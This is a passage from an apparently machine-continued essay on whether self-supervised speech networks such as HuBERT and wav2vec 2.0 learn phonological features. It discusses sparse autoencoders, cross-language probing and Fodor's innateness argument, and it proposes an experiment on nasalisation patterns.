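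Few of the reported entries look like distinctive features. One responds to the syllable "ba", so it is even more specific than the entry for *b* in the invented speech network. Aparin and colleagues also tried to erase the vowel in the name of the letter A by deleting the entries that best distinguished it. They had to delete 1,152 entries, 19 per cent of the dictionary, before the vowel became almost unrecognisable. Other vowels remained recognisable until the researchers had deleted over 27 per cent. The information about the vowel was therefore partly separate from the information about other vowels, but it was spread over hundreds of entries.

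Aparin and colleagues also labelled each entry with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for most of its activity. At least one active entry had the correct label in 89 per cent of HuBERT's frames and 92 per cent of Whisper's. This test is lenient, because about 50 entries are active at a time and only one has to be right. Neither this test nor Parra's measured whether a single entry covers all voiced or all nasal sounds.

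These results are compatible with the successful analogies. In the invented speech network, *b* equals *d* − *t* + *p* in the activations whichever dictionary the analyst uses. But in the larger dictionary, *b* activates only its own entry, so the equation doesn't hold for the strengths of the entries. A network can therefore have a clear voicing direction even if its SAE has no general voicing entry.

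### The same network trained on different languages

*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) compares four wav2vec 2.0 models with the same architecture, trained one each on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. It tests each model on all four languages and Thai, using probes to identify the speech sound, the speaker and, in the three tone languages, the tone.

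The results were similar whatever the training language. Probes for sounds and tones were most accurate in the middle layers. A version trained on the test language had an advantage, but it appeared only from about the fourth to sixth layer and was usually small. The advantage was largest for Vietnamese, which also had the most training data (13,000 hours, compared with 960 for English). Gubian and colleagues conclude that the structure of the representations is largely independent of the training language.

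The networks also separated the speaker's identity from the speech sounds, which Reiss and Volenec thought a child would struggle to do. In all four versions, the directions that distinguish speakers were nearly at right angles to those that distinguish speech sounds. Gubian and colleagues suggest that this happens because the two vary independently, since any speaker can produce any vowel. In support, they found that tones and speech sounds were most separate in Mandarin, less so in Vietnamese and least in Thai, the same order in which the languages rank by how independently tones and sounds occur. The networks keep the speaker's identity, which a phonology must discard, but they can separate it from the speech sounds without a list of features.

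A probe can detect language-specific information that other methods miss. In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of wav2vec 2.0 on 831 hours of Dutch and compared it with an English version, a multilingual version and one trained on recordings without speech. Probes identified Dutch sounds clearly better in the Dutch version. The advantage was less clear when the researchers checked whether two examples of one phoneme were closer together than examples of two different phonemes. They suggest that the Dutch information occupies a small subspace, which a probe can single out but has little effect on overall distances.

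That small subspace may matter a great deal, even though Gubian and colleagues found similar overall structure across languages. De Heer Kloots and colleagues also trained all four versions to transcribe Dutch, using 78 hours of transcribed recordings. On similar recordings, the Dutch version made 10.4 errors per hundred words, the multilingual one 12.7, the English one 21.5 and the non-speech one 43.5. Earlier training on speech in general therefore helps with Dutch, and earlier training on Dutch helps further.

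### Features from sound and meaning

The self-supervised networks learn from sound alone. Phonologists also use word meanings to find features. They group the *p* of *kitap* with the *b* of *kitabım* only because both words mean "book". In a small simulation, phonologists gave a network both kinds of evidence. Their invented language has five one-vowel words: *a* "grain", *e* "egg", *i* "eggs", *o* "goat" and *u* "goats". Each plural has a higher vowel than its singular. The network receives the vowel's two main resonant frequencies and the word's meaning, and connects them through a middle level of 50 units.

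After 10,000 examples, the phonologists compared the patterns in the network's middle level when it produced each word. The cosine similarity was 0.66 for *i* and *u*, which share a resonance and a plural meaning, and 0.67 for *e* and *o*, which share a resonance and a singular meaning. Phonologists describe these groups with vowel height. For *e* and *i*, which share only the meaning "egg", the cosine similarity was 0.54.

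The same network grouped the same vowels differently when it learned from different data. When it received only the sounds, *a* and *u* also became similar, with a cosine of 0.72, because the lower resonance of *a* in this language happens to equal the higher resonance of *u*. When the phonologists swapped the words for "goat" and "goats", the strongest similarities followed meaning alone, so *e* and *u*, now both singular, became more alike than *e* and *o*.

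The simulation is only a demonstration because it uses just five words, and its designers supplied the meanings already divided into parts such as "goat" and "plural". But it shows that sound patterns can determine which features a learner builds, as Mielke and Odden propose. A network trained only on recordings gets no direct information about meaning, so a feature that phonologists use could still be learnable even if the network failed to develop it.

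### What is left of Fodor's argument

Fodor held that learners can only test hypotheses framed in concepts they already have. Training a speech network adjusts its weights slightly to reduce errors, and a voicing direction develops without the network appearing to form or test a hypothesis about voicing. If such a direction counts as a primitive concept, networks are a counterexample to Fodor's account of learning.

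A defender of Fodor could reply that training only selects from what the network's architecture already allows it to represent. This is true in a sense, but the same architecture could also represent laughter, the speaker's identity or the Evenki class of *v*, *s* and *g*. Such a broad capacity is very different from an innate list of about thirty features, and it would not explain why languages use similar features.

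The networks nevertheless have a good deal built in. Engineers made HuBERT's first training targets by clustering short stretches of sound by their MFCCs, whose frequency scale imitates human hearing. Wav2vec 2.0 assigns stretches of sound to entries in a codebook. In both cases the engineers supplied discrete categories in advance, and the network learned their contents from recordings. Odden proposes a similar division for children, and Reiss and Volenec object that he does not explain where discrete symbols come from. These networks support part of their objection, because the discreteness did not come from the data alone, but they are not evidence that [voice] is innate.

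The networks also weaken the card game as an argument for innate features. WavLM's directions extend to sounds that English lacks, and *Pretrained self-supervised speech models can recognize unseen consonants* (2026) reports a similar ability for clicks, which occur in few languages. A learner can thus detect differences that it did not need in its earlier experience.

Reiss and Volenec can still deny that the networks have learned phonology. In their theory, features have no acoustic content, so a direction that gradually changes the sound of a consonant belongs to phonetics. The way a network learns also does not show how children learn. The versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 that Choi and colleagues tested were trained on 60,000 hours of speech, almost seven years without a break. The smaller English network in Gubian and colleagues' comparison was trained on only 960 hours, or 40 days,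 so the amount of data is not always unrealistic. The networks show that a general learner can acquire much of what innate features were supposed to provide, but children might still have innate features.

### An experiment to separate the learner from the data

Researchers already have most of what they need to vary the learner and the data separately. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) describes versions of wav2vec 2.0 trained with identical settings on French, English, Mandarin and non-speech sounds, alongside an untrained version. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) also uses untrained and non-speech networks as controls. But neither set of languages isolates a single sound pattern, because languages such as French and Mandarin differ in sounds, words and speakers at once.

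A better experiment would use edited versions of the same recordings. In the first version, *b*, *d* and *g* would become nasal after a nasal consonant. In the second, *v*, *s* and *g* would do so, as in Evenki. The third would have neither pattern. Researchers would train several architectures on each version, with several seeds and the same number of hours, and include untrained and non-speech networks as controls. They would then use SAEs with different seeds, and other methods, to look for directions that group either set of consonants.

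| Result | Most likely source of the grouping |
|---|---|
| *b*, *d* and *g* form a group even in untrained networks | The sound wave, as the architecture processes it |
| They form a group in every architecture, but only after training on speech | The phonetics of speech |
| They form a group in one architecture, whatever the speech data | The learner |
| Each set forms a group only in networks trained on its pattern | The sound patterns of the language |
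| A group appears with only one type of SAE | The analyst's method |

Researchers would also have to remove the shared direction to check that the network uses it. If it does, the network's predictions after nasal consonants should change for all three sounds in the set but not for other sounds.

They could also leave every example of *g* after a nasal out of the training data. A network that had memorised separate facts about *b* and *d* would have no basis for predicting a nasal in place of *g*. One that had learned a feature for voiced stops should extend the pattern to *g*, just as English speakers extend the plural pattern to an unfamiliar sound when they add *s* to *Bach*. In the Evenki version, a network that had learned the pattern only for *v* and *s* would have little basis for extending it to *g*. If it did so as readily as in the first version, it would be extending patterns indiscriminately,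 and its success with *b*, *d* and *g* would not be evidence of a feature.
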